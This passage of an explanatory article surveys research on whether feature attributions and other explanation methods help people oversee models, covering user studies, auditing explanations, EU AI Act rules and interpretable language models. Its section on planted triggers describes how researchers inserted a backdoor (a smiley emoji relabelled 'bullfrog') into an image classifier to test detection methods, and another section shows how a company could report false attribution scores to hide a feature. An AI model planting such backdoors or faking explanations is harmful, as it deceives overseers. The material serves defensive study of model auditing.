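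They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines, and influence functions, which list the training examples that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

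| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been warned. SmoothGrad did lower the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal model at 4, whereas influence functions made people equally doubtful about both. A rating of 3 wouldn't stop a careless team from using the model, though it might prompt a careful team to investigate.

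*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations differ detectably, a person looking at a single model still has to notice the difference and understand what it means.

Once someone suspects the tag, they no longer need an explanation, because they can add the tag to other images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues identified the spurious models this way.

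### Locating planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular output whenever a trigger appears in the input. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in an image classifier. For one, they pasted a smiley emoji into 1 in every 3,000 training images and relabelled those images "bullfrog". After training, the emoji made the network output "bullfrog" in 96% of cases.

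This is an easier test for attribution methods than finding an unknown shortcut, because the researchers gave them images that contained the trigger. They ran sixteen methods on 100 such images for each of two networks and measured how strongly each map correlated with the true position of the patch. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, a sampling version of the Shapley value and two other perturbation-based methods did modestly better than it on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, did not. Occlusion is also the method closest to querying the model directly. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so its success with a single square patch may not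 carry over to other faults.

Correlation is a strict measure of whether a map would help someone find the trigger. The patch covered 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 8%. A map that highlighted a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, although anyone who saw it would find the emoji immediately. The results therefore show that most maps locate the trigger imprecisely, but they don't show that people would miss it.

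Casper and colleagues also tested nine feature synthesis methods, which create images that cause a chosen output and so don't require an example of the trigger. They asked 1,000 people to look at these images and pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin. With any single method, they picked the right trigger at most half the time on average. No method worked when the trigger was a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, applied to the whole picture.

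The researchers conclude that synthesis methods do more with less information. That is plausible, but they measured one group of methods with human answers and the other with pixel correlations. They also point out that trojans create unusually strong links between a feature and an output, so real faults are probably harder to find.

### Does a more accurate explanation help people?

Researchers usually score attributions with faithfulness metrics or by how well the attributions locate an object, assuming that those with better scores will help people more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, questioned this assumption. They showed 320 lay users an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some users also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

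On a mixture of ordinary images and images altered to fool the classifier, users who saw only the confidence score were right 72.4% of the time. GradCAM heatmaps made almost no difference (72.6%), while similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1%. On a harder task with 120 breeds of dog, users were right 61.7% of the time with the confidence score alone, 60.6% with GradCAM, 57.2% with similar training images and 56.7% with a perturbation-based heatmap.

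Heatmaps looked more useful on photographs of everyday things. With images weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, the classifier alone, accepting labels above a confidence threshold, reached 80.8% accuracy. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But a program that highlights the main object in a picture, without using the classifier at all, produced heatmaps that gave a similar gain. The heatmaps may therefore have helped people see what was in the image without giving them any information about the model. Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common metrics for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people performed.

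Their methods differed in appearance as well as accuracy, so the study can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with an artificial task. They drew random wiggly curves and added a peak to those in class A and a valley to those in class B. The curves already had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so a viewer couldn't tell which one mattered. A heatmap, supposedly from an AI, highlighted the stretch with the added peak or valley. For three of the four groups, they shifted the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch.

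The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Heatmap's overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. This suggests a threshold beyond which the highlighting is so inaccurate that the explanation is almost worthless. A small improvement to a bad explanation may therefore not help anyone.

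Even in the 100% group, where the heatmaps were fully correct, some participants scored very well while others stayed close to guessing. The heatmaps showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. How well participants thought they understood the explanations was related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. An overseer with a poor explanation may therefore not realise that anything is wrong.

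The study used no real model and tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift, so it doesn't show how people react when a heatmap highlights a suppressor.

### Checking an explanation from someone you don't trust

A company has reasons to present its decisions as fair, and it controls both the model and the program that explains the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether an outsider could catch the company giving false explanations. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, but can't run the model on other inputs. Rejected job applicants who pool their letters would be in this position.

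They treat an explanation of a case x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside that region. A company might state, for example, that it rejects nearly all applicants with less than two years' experience and no degree. The error of the explanation is the share of other cases in the region for which the rule gives the wrong decision:

local loss = Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

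The auditor chooses how much error to tolerate and tries to estimate how many of the company's explanations exceed that limit. To do this, she needs other cases in the same regions. The crucial quantity is the locality λ, the share of all cases that the smallest region contains.

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 cases. If each region contains 1% of all applicants, she can expect about 100 cases in each and can count the exceptions. If each region contains one applicant in a million, she can expect only 0.01 cases in each. Nearly every explanation then covers nobody in her sample except the person who received it, so the company could have written anything without her detecting it. To expect ten cases per region, she would need ten million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for small error tolerances, the number of cases any auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and they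 give a procedure that succeeds with about that many.

Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to another. They prove that any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either gives the wrong class for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. Images have thousands of features, and this limit is already about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and less than one in a billion with 20.

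This result applies to gradients, LIME and anchors, although anchors on small tables can have large enough regions to check. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because its scores don't come with a region or a rule. An auditor can check whether the scores add up to the right total, but false scores can also pass this check. In the loan example, the refused applicant's scores were −2 for income and −3 for debt. If the bank wanted to hide the role of income, it could report 0 and −5, which also add up to −5.

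Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can verify explanations in such cases. An auditor who can choose the inputs can create as many cases inside a region as they like, but could also test the model directly for whatever the explanation was supposed to reveal. A successful audit also wouldn't prove that an explanation is harmless, since a rule can match the model perfectly and still mislead people about the target.

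### Critics and practitioners

Haufe and colleagues take the strictest view. They argue that methods which credit suppressors are unreliable for quality control, because experts who compare the highlighted features with their own expectations can misjudge the model. They extend this argument to confounders, which influence both the inputs and the target. To recognise a confounder, a developer must first know which features are associated with the target, and these methods don't show that.

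Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining a concrete question and running the model to answer it. An overseer could do this instead of using attributions in most of the cases in the table at the start of this section, but may not know which question to ask.

Many practitioners are more positive. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used feature attribution. About three quarters found explanations helpful, 15 of them significantly and 11 moderately. Their goals included understanding patterns in data, increasing trust and debugging models. Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

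The same people had little basis for judging whether the explanations were correct. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Eighteen chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, sixteen because it was popular, and only ten because it was backed by rigorous research. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

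The critics and the practitioners could both be right. If a method ranks a patient's ID number as the most important input, and the developer removes it and finds that accuracy on new patients hardly changes or even improves, the attribution has been useful whether or not the method has any formal guarantee. This is because the evidence comes from the test on new patients, and the developer only used the attribution to choose what to test. When nothing in the ranking looks suspicious, it leads to no further test, so the developer has to rely on the method itself. That matters most for oversight, where people often want assurance that a fault is absent.

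A similar problem applies to the 58.8% of survey respondents who wanted to increase trust. An explanation that increases trust without being checked can make oversight worse, and the survey does not show that the respondents' trust was justified.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on explanations. Article 13, which Haufe and colleagues quote, requires companies to design high-risk systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation,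 even if a human was involved in the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

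Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't cover it under the amended *Article 113*, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is uncertain for now because it concerns only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

None of the three articles prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method, or specifies which kind of correctness an explanation needs. For a refused loan applicant, the "main elements" of a decision could be the entries that were enough for a refusal, the features that put her below the average applicant, or the changes that would get her the loan. These can be different features, and no common attribution method identifies all of them. If the bank sends her a list of SHAP values, it explains only how she compares with the average applicant, but she may well read the list as one of the other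 explanations. The European Commission has to publish guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems by August 2027, which may clarify this.

### Language models

Input attributions are less prominent in research on the internals of modern models than their popularity among practitioners suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 18% covered feature attribution, 31% covered concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal states in terms people understand, and 19% covered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. These figures reflect what researchers publish, and companies may use a different mix of tools to oversee their most advanced models.

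For a language model, an input attribution scores the words of the prompt. This can help someone find which sentence in a long document led to an answer. But it doesn't describe the steps between the prompt and the answer, and an overseer who worries that the model reasons badly or pursues the wrong aim needs to know about those steps.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explaining a finished model is the wrong approach, because nobody trained the model to make the explanation valid. They work at Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start, and include Julius Adebayo, who led the study of unknown shortcuts.

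Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters, differs from an ordinary language model in two ways. First, it learns by filling in hidden words, so an attribution method can remove a word by hiding it and still give the model the kind of input it was trained on. This avoids the standard objection to deletion tests, that they give a model inputs unlike its training data. Second, it has a layer of concepts just before its output. To train this layer, the developers labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using a library of over 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and a part they don't cover, so a user can see how much each one added.

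Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that such constraints reduced capability, as people usually worry they will, but only by a small amount that stayed the same as models grew. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B's developers reported this result themselves, and the model is far smaller than the most advanced ones.

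An exact sum doesn't solve the suppressor problem. Suppose a model judges whether customers are satisfied, and polite wording is equally common in praise and complaints but raises the activation of a "satisfied" concept. The best output layer would subtract some of the "polite" concept to correct for this. The negative contribution of politeness would be arithmetically exact, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that polite customers are less satisfied.

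The concept layer makes direct tests easier. An overseer who suspects that a concept influences an answer can suppress that concept, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. With an ordinary language model, she can run a similar test by editing the words of the prompt, but she has no labelled concepts to suppress.
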